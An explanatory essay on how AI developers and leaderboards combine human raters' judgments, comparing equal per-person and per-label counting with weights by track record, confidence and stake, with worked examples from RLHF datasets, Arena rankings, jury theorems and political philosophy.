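# Whose judgment should count for more in AI evaluation and feedback: equal votes, or weights by track record, confidence and stake

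## What is being combined, and what counts as a weight?

Companies that build AI systems, and the organisations that test them, rely on large numbers of people to judge which of two answers is better, how serious a flaw is, or how likely some future development is. These people disagree, so somebody has to choose an aggregation rule, the procedure that turns many judgments into one result. The simplest rules count everyone equally. Others give more weight to people who have been right before, who say they are sure, who have bet money on their answer, or who will have to live with the consequences.

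Social choice theory studies how a group can combine its members' preferences or judgments. It took its modern form with the economist Kenneth Arrow's work in 1951. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice for AI Alignment* that AI developers should draw on this theory because they already combine people's views, whether or not they have thought about the rule they use.

### Three kinds of judgment

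A preference label is a rater's statement that one AI answer is better than another. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how the AI company Anthropic collected such labels. Paid workers chatted with a model that offered two replies at each turn, and they picked the more helpful and honest one. For example, if a worker wants help with a complaint to a landlord and picks a short, firm reply over a long, apologetic one, that choice is the label. There is no answer key, and another sensible person might have picked the apologetic reply. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the workers on only about 63% of about 320 comparisons, where coin flips would have given 50%.

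A red-team report is a tester's account of harmful behaviour found in a model. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 crowdworkers tried to make Anthropic's models misbehave. Each attempt produced a short description of the plan, a transcript, and the worker's own rating of how well it went, from 0 to 4. A tester might talk a model into explaining how to get past a neighbour's door lock and rate the attempt a 3. Anyone can check the transcript to see what the model wrote, but how bad it was is a matter of opinion. Three reviewers read and rated each of 1,000 sampled transcripts, and their ratings, combined with the original tester's, had a Fleiss's kappa of 0.32, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

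A forecast is a probability attached to a future event. In December 2026, a forecaster might give an 80% chance that a company other than Google will have the top-rated model on a certain public leaderboard at the end of June 2027. Anyone can check the leaderboard on that date, so forecasters build up a record that others can score. Building such a record is much harder for someone whose judgment is a preference for firm letters over apologetic ones.

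### From clicks to scores

Preference labels affect chatbots mainly through RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback. The developer first collects pairs of answers and people's choices between them. It then uses these choices to train a reward model, a second AI model that scores answers numerically, so that chosen answers tend to score higher than rejected ones. Finally, the developer adjusts the chatbot, through repeated trial, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

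Turning choices into scores takes some assumption about how the two relate, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each option a single score $s$ and makes the chance of winning a comparison depend only on the difference in scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%.

Solving the formula for the score difference gives the log odds of winning, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. A probability of 80% means odds of four to one, and its log odds are 1.39. This scale is useful because independent pieces of evidence add up on it. Someone who starts from even odds and sees one piece of evidence worth 1.39 arrives at 80%. A second, independent piece of equal strength raises the total to 2.77, or about 94%.

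Training then searches for the scores that make the observed choices as probable as possible, and each label contributes one term to the sum being maximised. Labellers don't usually vote on each pair. In Anthropic's project, the worker who held the conversation was normally the only judge of its replies. The reward model combines these judgments by fitting one set of scores to everyone's choices. Conitzer and colleagues describe this as "a rather intransparent form of preference aggregation", which seems fair. The resulting score predicts what the labellers would choose, and it predicts other people's choices only to the extent that those people resemble the labellers.

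Public leaderboards use the same calculation. The best known is run by Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types a request, sees replies from two unnamed models and votes for one. Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, giving a score to each AI model rather than each answer, and ranks the models by score. On 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard covered 427 models and was based on 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, and another version of Gemini 4 followed with 1,520. Under the usual convention for such ratings, in which a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one, a seven-point lead means the first model would beat the second about 51% of the time.

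When margins are that thin, a few labels can have a large effect. Huang et al. (2026) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* that removing 0.003% of the votes could change which model came first on Chatbot Arena.

This calculation uses no information about the voter. *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, by Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, points out that the statistical model makes the chance of a win independent of who is judging. The short example in *Arena-Rank*, the ranking software LMArena has published, loads columns for the first model, the second model and the winner, but none for the voter.

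### The possible weights

A weight is a number that multiplies a judgment before it goes into the total. If one forecaster says 80% and another says 50%, equal weights give an average of 65%. If the first has twice the weight of the second, the average is (2 × 80 + 50) / 3, or 70%. With preference labels, each label's weight multiplies its term in the sum, so a label of weight two acts like two identical labels.

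Six ways of setting the weights recur in work on AI:

- Equal per person. Everyone has the same total influence, however many judgments they give. A rule of this kind is person-weighted.
- Equal per label. Every single judgment counts once, so people who give more of them have more influence. Such a rule is label-weighted.
- Track-record weight, which grows with a person's measured past accuracy.
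- Confidence weight, which grows with how sure the person says they are of this particular judgment. The same person can weigh a lot on one question and little on the next.
- Money stake, meaning what a person puts at risk and loses if their judgment proves wrong.
- Personal stake, meaning how much a person gains or loses from the decision itself.

Weighting people by track record requires a measure of accuracy. The most common one for forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the 80% forecast about the leaderboard comes true, its score is (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. Lower scores are better, and it takes an average over many questions to learn much about a forecaster.

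"Stake" is confusing because people use it in both of the last two senses, which can favour opposite people. Suppose a city is considering letting an AI system decide housing-benefit claims, and asks how likely the system is to reject more than 5% of valid claims in its first year. A trader abroad bets $10,000 that it will not. A tenant who would lose her flat if the system rejected her claim bets nothing. Between these two, the trader gets all the influence if judgments are weighted by money staked, and the tenant gets it all if they are weighted by personal stake.

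The reasons behind the two weights also differ. A trader loses money if his bet is wrong, which gives him a motive to be accurate, but the bet only works if some later event can settle it. The tenant's claim to be heard rests on how the decision would affect her, not on her skill as a forecaster, and it holds even for questions that no event will ever settle, such as how politely the system should explain a refusal. Conitzer and colleagues mean this second sense when they write of a "stakeholder population", the people an AI system will affect and whose preferences developers would ideally take into account.

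Which kind of weight a rater deserves depends partly on whether the rater is standing in for the developer, giving evidence about a fact, or exercising a right to have a say.

### Counting labels is different from counting people

Much AI practice doesn't give each person one vote, even though that sounds like the natural default. Suppose ten raters label pairs of answers. One rater gives 910 of the 1,000 labels, and the other nine give 10 each. The first rater has 91% of the influence if every label counts equally, but only 10% if every person does.

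Counting by person instead of by label can reverse the result. Suppose the busy rater always chooses the brief answer and the other nine always choose the detailed one. When every label counts equally, brief answers win 91% of comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry fit puts them ahead by 2.31 points. To count by person, the developer divides each label's weight by the number of labels its rater gave. Brief answers then win 10% of the weighted comparisons and fall 2.20 points behind. The same labels would therefore train a chatbot to give brief answers under the first method and detailed answers under the second.

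Anonymity, a standard test of equality in voting theory, does not detect this. A rule is anonymous if the result stays the same when two voters swap ballots. Label-weighting passes because it does not use raters' identities, so the scores would be the same if a different rater had supplied the 910 labels. The test is meant to prevent rules from favouring particular people, and it was designed for elections in which everyone casts one ballot.

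Anthropic's early data had a milder form of the same imbalance. Bai and colleagues report that when they reviewed their workforce, roughly 20 crowdworkers had supplied about 80% of the data, an average of about 4% each. They treated all the comparisons they kept as "binary and of equal weight", so the most prolific workers had the most influence on the reward model. The red-teaming project was somewhat less concentrated: about 50 of roughly 300 workers produced about 80% of the attacks.

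Pay helps explain who ended up with more influence. Anthropic sent its high-priority tasks to a group of around 30 workers, about half from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who were paid by the task, and about half from Upwork, who were paid by the hour. The Mechanical Turk workers produced 80–85% of the group's comparisons in a typical week, because they took on more work and had a reason to finish conversations quickly. On average, each had roughly four to six times the influence of an Upwork worker, though nobody seems to have intended this as a judgment about whose opinion was better.

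The evidence from these projects on whether concentration does harm is mixed. Payment by the task encouraged some red-teamers to reuse a template, asking for an insulting term for one group after another, which raised their totals but added little information. But when Ganguli and colleagues reanalysed their results with controls for unusually prolific and unusually effective workers, their main findings about which models were hardest to attack held. This is reassuring about comparisons between models, but it is weaker evidence about a reward model, which reflects its labellers' preferences in much finer detail. Heavy labelling may also lower the quality of the labels. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook, lists rater fatigue over long sessions among the reasons a recorded choice can differ from the rater's actual preference.

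Those two projects date from 2022. Arena is a current case, and its *FAQ* invites visitors to submit as many votes as they like. The leaderboard displays the number of votes but not the number of voters, so an outsider cannot tell from it how much of the total came from a few frequent voters. Arena's calculation uses weights to correct for how often each model appears, but has no comparable correction for how often each person votes. Its software shows some models more often than others, and Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a policy document, explains that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased whatever the sampling rates.

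### Choosing raters is already weighting

Someone decides whose answers to include before any formula is applied. A developer who recruits some people, tests them and dismisses a few has given those who remain a weight of one and everyone else a weight of zero, even if the developer describes the later count as equal.

Anthropic's procedure had several such steps. The company invited US-based Mechanical Turk workers who held the platform's "master" qualification, because it had found in spot-checks, though not in a systematic study, that the wider and international pool gave poorer data. It then reviewed the 20 or so most prolific workers, drew up a list of "select" workers to keep, and banned a small number whose data was very poor. Bai and colleagues guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also judge answers well, so they assessed workers on the sophistication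 and variety of their dialogues rather than on accuracy. This amounts to weighting by track record, with dialogue quality as a proxy for past accuracy. They had reasons for avoiding the more obvious measure, agreement with other raters. When they had workers review one another's conversations, those who often raised difficult subjects tended to get lower agreement scores because the choices they faced were harder.

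Developers also give some individual labels zero weight. Anthropic's interface let workers mark how strongly they preferred one reply, and the company discarded every comparison marked with the weakest preference. This is close to a confidence weight with only two values, but strength of preference is not the same as confidence, since a rater can be sure that one answer is slightly better.

Arena similarly gives no weight to votes that people cast after they learn the models' names. Until May 2026 it also left out votes from an experiment that turned some one-to-one chats into comparisons. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), these votes now count, and they involve longer, harder requests and more programming. Including them shifted influence towards people who use chatbots for that sort of work, though Arena presented the change mainly as a way to get more votes and steadier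 ranks. Arena also screens for malicious users, who could alter the ranking with roughly a thousand votes, according to an offline simulation in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*.

Weighting the selected people equally gives no weight to those who were left out. In Anthropic's survey of its select workers, none of the 28 respondents reported being 55 or older. Switching from label-weighting to person-weighting would have redistributed influence among those workers, but older users of the chatbot would still have had none.

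## When does anyone deserve more than an equal say?

Whether it matters that a pool of raters includes nobody over 55 depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that AI developers give raters, usually without saying which one they mean: extension, evidence and authority. Who should count for more depends on the role.

### Three roles for a rater

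In the extension role, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to look at. A rater should answer as the designers would, and designers can overrule any label they dislike. The designers should recruit people who tend to agree with them, test those people against the designers' own "gold" labels, and drop anyone who strays too far. Raters earn extra weight by predicting the designers' answers best. Leaving an age group out of the rater pool does no harm unless it makes those predictions worse.

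Raters who give evidence know something the designers don't, so a designer who disagrees with them has a reason to reconsider. Their evidence may be about the world, such as whether a chatbot has stated the right dose of a drug. The developer should then look for expertise, can leave out people who lack it, and can take agreement between raters as an encouraging sign. Their evidence may instead be about other people, such as whether most of the public would find a joke offensive. The developer then needs a representative sample, as in a poll, and disagreement is part of the finding. If 60% of people are offended, the developer wants to know that percentage, which a simple "yes" would leave out.

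Authority is different because the raters' choice gives the developer a reason to act whether or not the choice is correct. Being hired to label data isn't enough to give someone this authority. Coyne thinks a group can have it if its members are a random or representative selection of the population and the developer agrees to be bound by their decisions. He calls such a group a "mini-legislature". Gold labels and agreement scores don't apply here because there is no prior answer to match. Majority rule is the usual starting point, but Coyne leaves room for giving members of minority groups extra weight, so authority doesn't automatically mean one person, one vote.

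Coyne reads InstructGPT, OpenAI's influential RLHF project of 2022, as a case of extension. Its researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", answered raters' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and used 75% agreement with their own judgments as a soft cut-off for applicants. He classes Anthropic's project of the same year as evidence. Anthropic let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, and hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for lighter checking. His reading is plausible. American crowdworkers picked for the quality of their dialogues do not represent any wider population, which rules out authority, even though letting them decide what "harmless" means looks a bit like it.

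Coyne objects that developers set up a process for one role and then add parts that belong to another, which he calls self-defeat. If a company asks raters what the community finds offensive and then dismisses those who disagree with its own staff, it measures neither group's view well. He finds examples in the two projects that he calls minor. OpenAI also asked applicants how well they could recognise sensitive speech about different groups, which suggests it wanted knowledge that its own researchers lacked. Anthropic kept a Slack channel for hard cases, where its own opinions could influence judgments that were supposed to be independent. Coyne allows that running the project may have required this.

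Extension and authority cannot be combined, because a developer who selects and corrects raters for agreement destroys the independence that authority needs. Extension usually conflicts with evidence too, unless the designers want raters to track the facts or the public's views. Evidence and authority combine more easily. For example, people have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because the court picked the jurors at random.

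No one knows how much damage the bad mixtures do. Coyne suggests that raters may agree so little partly because vague instructions leave them unsure whether to apply company policy or their own standards. This is a conjecture, and he calls for experiments on how instructions change people's answers.

### Why accuracy earns weight

When judgments serve as evidence, a mathematical proof supports weighting them unequally, but only for questions that have a right answer. A judgment of fact, such as whether a dose is safe, is right or wrong whatever the judge thinks, so we can define a probability $p$ that the judge is right. A judgment of preference reports what somebody wants, and it has no such probability because a person who prefers a firm letter to an apologetic one has not made a mistake.

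The oldest result is the Condorcet jury theorem, which Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each judge independently has the same chance $p$ of being right. If $p$ is above one half, a majority vote is more likely to be right as the (odd-numbered) group grows, and its chance of being right approaches 100%. With judges who are right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 64.8% of the time, a majority of 11 about 75%, and a majority of 101 about 98%. This happens because the share of correct votes in a large group is usually close to 60%, which is more than half. If $p$ is below one half, the majority is more likely to be wrong as the group grows.

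Condorcet's judges are all equally good, so equal votes suit them. For judges of unequal accuracy, suppose that answers A and B look equally likely before anyone votes, and that a judge with accuracy $p$ then votes for A. The chance of that vote was $p$ if A is right and $1-p$ if B is right, so the vote multiplies the odds on A by $p/(1-p)$. A judge with accuracy 0.9 multiplies them by nine, and a judge with accuracy 0.6 by only 1.5. When judges err independently, these factors multiply, which means that their logarithms add up. The group is right most often if it always picks the answer that is more probable given all the votes. To do that, it gives each judge the weight

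$$w = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and chooses the side with the larger total. A judge who does no better than a coin gets a weight of zero. One who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, because a vote from that judge is evidence for the other answer. If A was already the likelier answer, the log odds of that starting estimate go on A's side as well.

Shapley and Grofman present this rule in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (1984). Shapley had proved it in 1979, and Nitzan and Paroush published it in 1982. Dietrich's *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures* shows that an analogous rule holds for forecasts, where people state probabilities instead of voting.

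If three judges have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, their weights (natural log-odds) are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. The two weaker judges' combined weight is 0.81, so they can never outvote the first. The best rule is therefore to follow the first judge every time, which gives the right answer 90% of the time. A majority vote is right 79.2% of the time. This is the chance that the first judge is right and at least one other agrees (0.9 × 0.84 = 0.756), plus the chance that the first is wrong and both others are right (0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036).

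The advantage depends on the first judge really being that good. If the developer believes 0.9 and the truth is something else, the two rules compare like this:

| True accuracy of the first judge | Follow the first judge | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 90% | 79.2% |
| 0.75 | 75% | 72% |
| 0.69 | 69% | 69% |
| 0.60 | 60% | 64.8% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 60% |

The lines cross at 9/13, or about 0.69, where the first judge's odds equal the product of the other two judges' odds. Below that point, a majority vote does better. Equal votes also carry a risk. A developer who trusts the first judge when that judge's true accuracy is 0.6 loses about five percentage points of accuracy, while one who uses a majority vote when it is 0.9 loses almost eleven. In practice, nobody knows $p$, and weights estimated from past records have often performed worse than hoped.

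Following one person is the best rule only for some groups. Shapley and Grofman consider five judges, two with accuracy 0.9 and three with 0.6. Either strong judge alone is right 90% of the time, and a simple majority of all five is right 87.7% of the time. Optimal weighting raises this to 92.7%. Under that rule, the two strong judges decide when they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't, so even weak judges improve the group's accuracy. The exact weights hardly matter in this group. Giving each strong judge 26% of the total weight leads to the same decision in every possible case as giving each 47%, so rough estimates of accuracy can be enough.

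A judge's weight depends only on that judge's own accuracy, but how much influence the weight gives depends on the other judges. A judge with an accuracy of 0.9 decides every outcome when the other two judges have accuracies of 0.6, but would be outvoted by six such judges if they all agreed.

### When judges make the same mistakes

All of this assumes that the judges' errors are independent. Suppose an expert with accuracy 0.8 votes for B and four raters with accuracy 0.6 vote for A. The formula gives the raters 1.62 against the expert's 1.39, and A has about a 56% chance of being right. But if the four raters all copied their answer from the same website, the formula has counted one piece of evidence four times. Together they should get the weight of one rater, 0.41, so the chance that A is right drops to 27% and the expert should win.

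The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never influence one another still make related errors when they share evidence, concepts or working conditions. Raters comparing AI answers all read the same two replies. If one reply is fluent, confident and false, most raters may fall for it, so their accuracy on that question is below one half even though it is well above one half on average. Adding more such raters then makes the wrong result more likely.

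For averages of numerical estimates, *Why Are Experts Correlated?* gives a simple measure of the loss. If each pair among $J$ judges has errors with a correlation of $\rho$, that paper's formula makes the group worth

$$\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.3 are worth about 2.7 independent ones, and no number of them is ever worth more than 3.3. The tenth forecaster who reads the same newsletters as the other nine therefore adds very little, however good that person's record is.

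Shapley and Grofman's remedy is to sort people into blocs whose members tend to err together, find the best rule within each bloc, and treat each bloc as a single judge with its own accuracy and weight. This works if the correlation between blocs is small. They also construct cases where no set of weights works. Suppose that one of three judges is certain to be wrong, nobody knows which, and the other two are each usually right. A two-to-one majority is then worth following, but a unanimous vote must be wrong because it includes the judge who is certain to be wrong.

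### Standing that needs no test

One can force preferences into the formula. Shapley and Grofman suggest that where no correct choice exists, one can define it as whatever a majority of an enormous population would choose. Suppose 60% of users like firm letters and 40% like apologetic ones. A rater who always picks the firm letter then counts as perfectly accurate, and one who always picks the apologetic letter gets a negative weight. This is a reasonable way to predict the majority's choice, but it is terrible at giving the other 40% a say. Standard RLHF already leans in this direction because its methods assume, as Conitzer and colleagues point out, that everyone's labels reflect one true reward, apart from random noise.

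The argument for authority starts from the idea that people can have a right to a say without proving they are good judges. In *Democratic Authority*, David Estlund (2008) defends a version of it against epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. He breaks the case for epistocracy into three claims: some political decisions are better than others, some people know better than others which those are, and their knowledge entitles them to rule. Estlund accepts the first two but denies that the third follows from them. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks, and he calls the mistake the expert/boss fallacy.

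He thinks the inference fails because power over people needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept. Crazy and vicious objections don't count, but many mistaken ones do. Any claim that one group of citizens is wiser than another fails this test, because someone can always reasonably doubt it. Majority rule needs a justification too, since the majority rules the minority on each decision, but unequal votes also place some people formally and permanently under others.

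The classic case for unequal votes is John Stuart Mill's *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), which proposed extra votes for the better educated. Mill wrote that everyone should have a voice, but that giving everyone an equal voice was "a totally different proposition". When business partners disagree, one has to give way, and Mill thought it more unjust if that was the one with better judgment. He considered it an insult to have no vote, but thought only a fool would resent having fewer votes than a wiser neighbour. He wanted to measure ability by examinations, degrees and occupation, and called property a "supremely odious" basis for extra votes. Anyone, however poor, had to be able to claim the extra votes by passing a test. Commentators often describe the scheme as temporary, but *The Place of Plural Voting in Mill's Conception of Representative Government* (2015) argues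 that he meant it to last, which fits his remark that equal voting is "in principle wrong".

Estlund grants Mill that a good education helps people to govern well, but replies that educated people may also share some bias that does more harm than their education does good. Mill's own list illustrates the worry, since it ranks employers above labourers and bankers above tradesmen. Estlund argues in *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that correcting the group for race, class and sex may not be enough, because people only now know to correct for those biases and it would be hasty to assume there are no others left to discover.

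This objection is strong against proxies such as degrees but much weaker against a measured record. If a judge has been right about 90% of a large, representative set of drug doses, that score already reflects the effects of any hidden biases. The record doesn't establish that the judge should have authority over others, but it is still evidence of how reliably the judge assesses doses.

Estlund applies his requirement to the state's use of force, which limits how far his argument extends to AI, since people can ignore a chatbot without being punished. It applies better to a system that decides housing-benefit claims, which applicants cannot avoid, than to an app they can delete. He also declines to defend strictly equal votes, and he thinks competence has some relevance. A coin toss also treats everyone equally, but he thinks people prefer voting partly because they expect voters as a group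 to do better than the coin.

*The Right to a Competent Electorate* takes that last point further, arguing that people have a right not to have power exercised over them incompetently, and that universal suffrage violates it. It concedes that restricting the vote may also fail Estlund's test of acceptability, and claims only that the restriction is less unjust than universal suffrage. The disagreement is over whether it is worse to be ruled by people who don't know what they are doing or to be ranked below one's fellow citizens, which accuracy figures can't settle.

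### "Which answer is less harmful?"

Raters for AI companies often get questions that mix fact and value. Suppose a user plans to go ten days without food and asks how to get through it. Raters must decide which of two replies is less harmful, one that refuses and recommends seeing a doctor or one that lists warning signs and explains when to stop. The answer depends partly on the factual question of which reply would leave more readers in hospital. It also depends on value judgments about whether refusing to answer an adult harms them, and how much extra risk would be worth accepting to avoid that.

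A doctor whose accuracy on medical matters is 0.9 and two other raters whose accuracy is 0.6 might all believe that the detailed reply would put slightly more people in hospital, but disagree about whether to refuse. The doctor thinks a refusal does the user no harm, while the other two find it demeaning and would accept the small risk. The detailed reply wins with equal votes, but the refusal wins by 2.20 to 0.81 with log-odds weights, even though the doctor's medical accuracy has no bearing on what they disagree about.

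In another version of the story, the doctor knows that the detailed reply is safer, because most people who ask will fast anyway, and the other two wrongly believe it is dangerous. Equal votes now produce a refusal based on a medical mistake, while log-odds weights select the safer, detailed reply. In both versions, the developer sees only three labels and cannot tell from them which situation it is in.

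Mill would not have accepted the doctor's weight even here, if the decision counted as one of government. He insisted that the extra votes must never let the privileged group outweigh everybody else, and the doctor holds 73% of the total. He set this limit to stop the educated from legislating in their own interest, a danger the accuracy formula doesn't account for. He also thought that in matters that concern one person alone, that person's opinion should prevail, however foolish. By that standard, each user should decide the tone in which a chatbot answers them.

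Coyne advises splitting such questions up. A developer could first ask how likely each reply is to lead to injury, and weight the answers by accuracy. It could then show those estimates to a representative group, ask which reply is preferable given the risks, and count every member equally. Expertise about injury doesn't require a medical degree. People who have had an eating disorder may see dangers in the detailed reply that a doctor would miss, which is a reason to include them as witnesses whether or not those with the most to lose should have the most say.

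Splitting the question costs more and leaves the developer with considerable power. Someone has to decide how to weigh conflicting answers, and Coyne concedes that this decision must also fall under extension, evidence or authority. The developer also chooses how the questions are worded. If the first question covers only physical injury, the developer has already decided that nobody can be an expert on humiliation.

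## What does counting every person equally involve, and what does it give up?

Counting every person equally is still difficult after a developer has separated out the factual questions and put the rest to a representative group. People give different numbers of labels, some groups hardly appear in the pool, and even equal votes produce different winners under different voting rules.

### The case for equal votes

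People have a right to a say without passing a test, and on a matter of taste, such as how politely a chatbot should refuse a request, no one's accuracy could justify giving them a second vote.

With equal votes, the developer also doesn't have to estimate weights. A track-record weight requires test questions with known answers, and whoever chooses those questions decides what counts as skill. The estimate can also be wrong. In the earlier example of three judges, following an overrated expert did worse than a majority vote.

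An equal count is easy to check, because anyone who has the labels and an anonymous code for each rater can repeat it. It also limits the damage one careless person can do. In a pool of 1,000 people, nobody controls more than 0.1% of the total, however many labels they rush through. This limit holds only if each account belongs to a different person, since someone who poses as ten people gets ten votes.

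### Giving each person the same total

Training on preference labels means minimising a loss, a number that grows when the model gives a low probability to the choice a rater made. To count people equally, the developer averages the loss over each rater's own labels first, and then averages over the raters:

$$L = \frac{\sum_i w_i L_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad L_i = \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j=1}^{N_i} \ell_{ij}$$

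Here $\ell_{ij}$ is the loss on rater $i$'s $j$-th label, $N_i$ is the number of labels that rater gave, and $w_i$ is the rater's weight. Setting every $w_i$ to 1 makes the rule person-weighted.

Equal weights treat the raters equally, but they may still misrepresent the public. Suppose a pool has 80 younger and 20 older people, in a country where the two groups are the same size. Each older rater represents four times as many people as each younger one, so giving everyone in the country an equal say requires a weight $w_i$ four times as large for each older rater.

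*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) sets these weights using a method from citizens' assemblies, whose organisers choose members by sortition, a lottery with demographic quotas. The paper's method, DemPO, calculates each rater's chance of being selected for a panel that matches the population. Many lotteries can satisfy the quotas, and DemPO uses the one that makes the lowest individual chance as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. In the pool of 100, a panel of 20 with ten members from each group gives a younger rater a 12.5% chance and an older one a 50% chance, the same ratio of one to four.

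The developer can then draw one panel and train only on its members' labels, which Sana and colleagues call Hard Panel, or keep everyone's labels and weight each rater by their chance of selection, which they call Soft Panel. The Soft Panel loss equals the average Hard Panel loss over all the panels the lottery might draw.

They tested both on PRISM, a public dataset that records raters' demographics, using 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 people. They trained Llama models of up to 8 billion parameters and set the quotas to match US adults on seven attributes. An AI judge, GPT-5.2, ranked the models' answers to 3,000 questions by how well they followed 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had drawn up in a separate project. Reweighting everyone made little difference. At the largest size, the Soft Panel model beat the model trained on unweighted labels 52.0% of the time. The Hard Panel model,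 trained on a tenth of the data from 145 raters, beat the unweighted model 61.8% of the time.

This is weak evidence for equal representation. Soft Panel changed both the weight per person and the weight per group, so either or both could have produced its small lead. Hard Panel's bigger lead is puzzling, because both methods aim at the same target on average. Sana and colleagues found that larger changes to the model during training did not explain the bigger lead, but they trained on a single panel, and a different panel might have done worse. The panel they used met the American quotas even though only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States.

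An evaluator can avoid much of the reweighting by planning who will take part. Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, ran an evaluation called *HUMAINE* in which more than 20,000 people in the US and UK compared 27 chatbots. Each person talked to two unnamed models about a topic they chose, then picked the better one or called a tie. The project collected 21,352 judgments, about one per person, so counting each judgment equally gave almost the same result as counting each person equally.

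Prolific aimed for about 1,000 people in each of 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity or politics, which gives small groups more than their share of the sample. Its version of the Bradley–Terry model gives each chatbot a baseline score plus an adjustment for each group the rater belongs to. The adjustments shrink towards zero unless the data show a consistent pattern, which stops a few unusual raters from determining a whole group's adjustment. The final ranking weights each group by its share in the census to correct for the oversampling of small groups.

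Age groups disagreed most and political groups least, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model since replaced by newer ones, still came first in 97% of the statistical simulations. The differences between groups were too small to change the top of the ranking much, and reweighting groups matters little when they mostly agree on the winner.

### When counting people changes the result

For a simple average, the gap between counting labels and counting people has an exact formula. If rater $i$ gives $N_i$ labels and picks the brief answer in a share $x_i$ of them, then

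$$\text{label average} - \text{person average} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(N, x)}{\bar N}$$

where $\bar N$ is the average number of labels per rater. The covariance is large only if some people give many more labels than others and those people also have different preferences. In the earlier example, where one rater of ten gave 910 of the 1,000 labels and always chose the brief answer, the covariance is 81 and the average is 100. That gives the gap of 81 percentage points between 91% and 10%. If the busiest raters have the same mix of views as everyone else, the gap is zero, however unequal the workloads.

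One published check found little difference between counting every case equally and counting every rater equally. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked at 44 cases in PRISM where a rater had scored the same answer to the same request twice, at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They sorted the cases into four types and calculated the average gap for each type both ways. The two averages differed by less than a point within each type. Across all 44 cases, the average gap was 34.96 points with cases counted equally and 33.17 with raters counted equally.

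That is reassuring for the statistic they were checking, but it is only weak evidence about RLHF in general. They measured how much people contradicted themselves, not which answers people preferred, so a reward model could still reflect the preferences of its busiest raters. A developer who has rater codes can calculate the result both ways.

### Equal votes still need a voting rule

Suppose five raters have equal weight. Three rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst, and two rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every rival head to head. The Borda count, a voting rule, instead gives two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for last place. B therefore wins with seven points, against six for A and two for C.

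A reward model would also put B first. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that fitting a Bradley–Terry model to pooled comparisons ranks the options by Borda count, which here is each option's average chance of beating the others. The fitted scores make each option's predicted wins equal its actual wins, and a higher score means more predicted wins. B wins 70% of its comparisons and A wins 60%, so B scores about 0.31 points higher. That gap implies that B beats A 58% of the time, although three of the five raters prefer A.

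The proof assumes unlimited data and an equal chance of showing each pair. If the developer showed A against B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, the fit would put A first. Real reward models don't meet these conditions exactly, because they learn from limited data and have to generalise to answers nobody has compared. Arena also shows some pairs more than others, but its correction for sampling rates brings the calculation closer to the proof's conditions.

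B is a reasonable winner in some ways, since everyone ranks it first or second, while two of the five raters rank A last. C's influence is harder to defend, because all five consider C worse than B. If the developer removes C, A beats B by three to two. The choice between the two leading answers can therefore depend on which weaker answers the developer happened to include.

Pooling also hides who disagrees with whom. Haghtalab and colleagues describe two imaginary electorates that compare six models, a to f. In the first, 60% of users rank the models from a to f and 40% rank them in the reverse order. In the second, opinions are scattered, but everybody's favourite is a, b or c. Every head-to-head result is the same in both electorates, so both produce the same Bradley–Terry ranking. The top three models in that ranking include everyone's favourite in the second electorate, but in the first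 they are the three that 40% of users like least.

### Rules that make room for minorities

For such cases, Haghtalab and colleagues adapt local stability, a test from research on committee elections. A shortlist of $k$ models passes if, for every model left off it, at most $1/k$ of users prefer that model to everything on the list. In the divided electorate, the shortlist of a, b and c fails because 40% of users, more than a third, prefer f to all three. Replacing c with f makes the shortlist pass.

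The method builds the list in rounds, each time looking for models that suit the users whom earlier choices served badly. The theorem behind it limits the dissatisfied group to roughly $16/k$ of users, where $k$ is the number of models in the list, so it rules out nothing until the list has more than 16 models.

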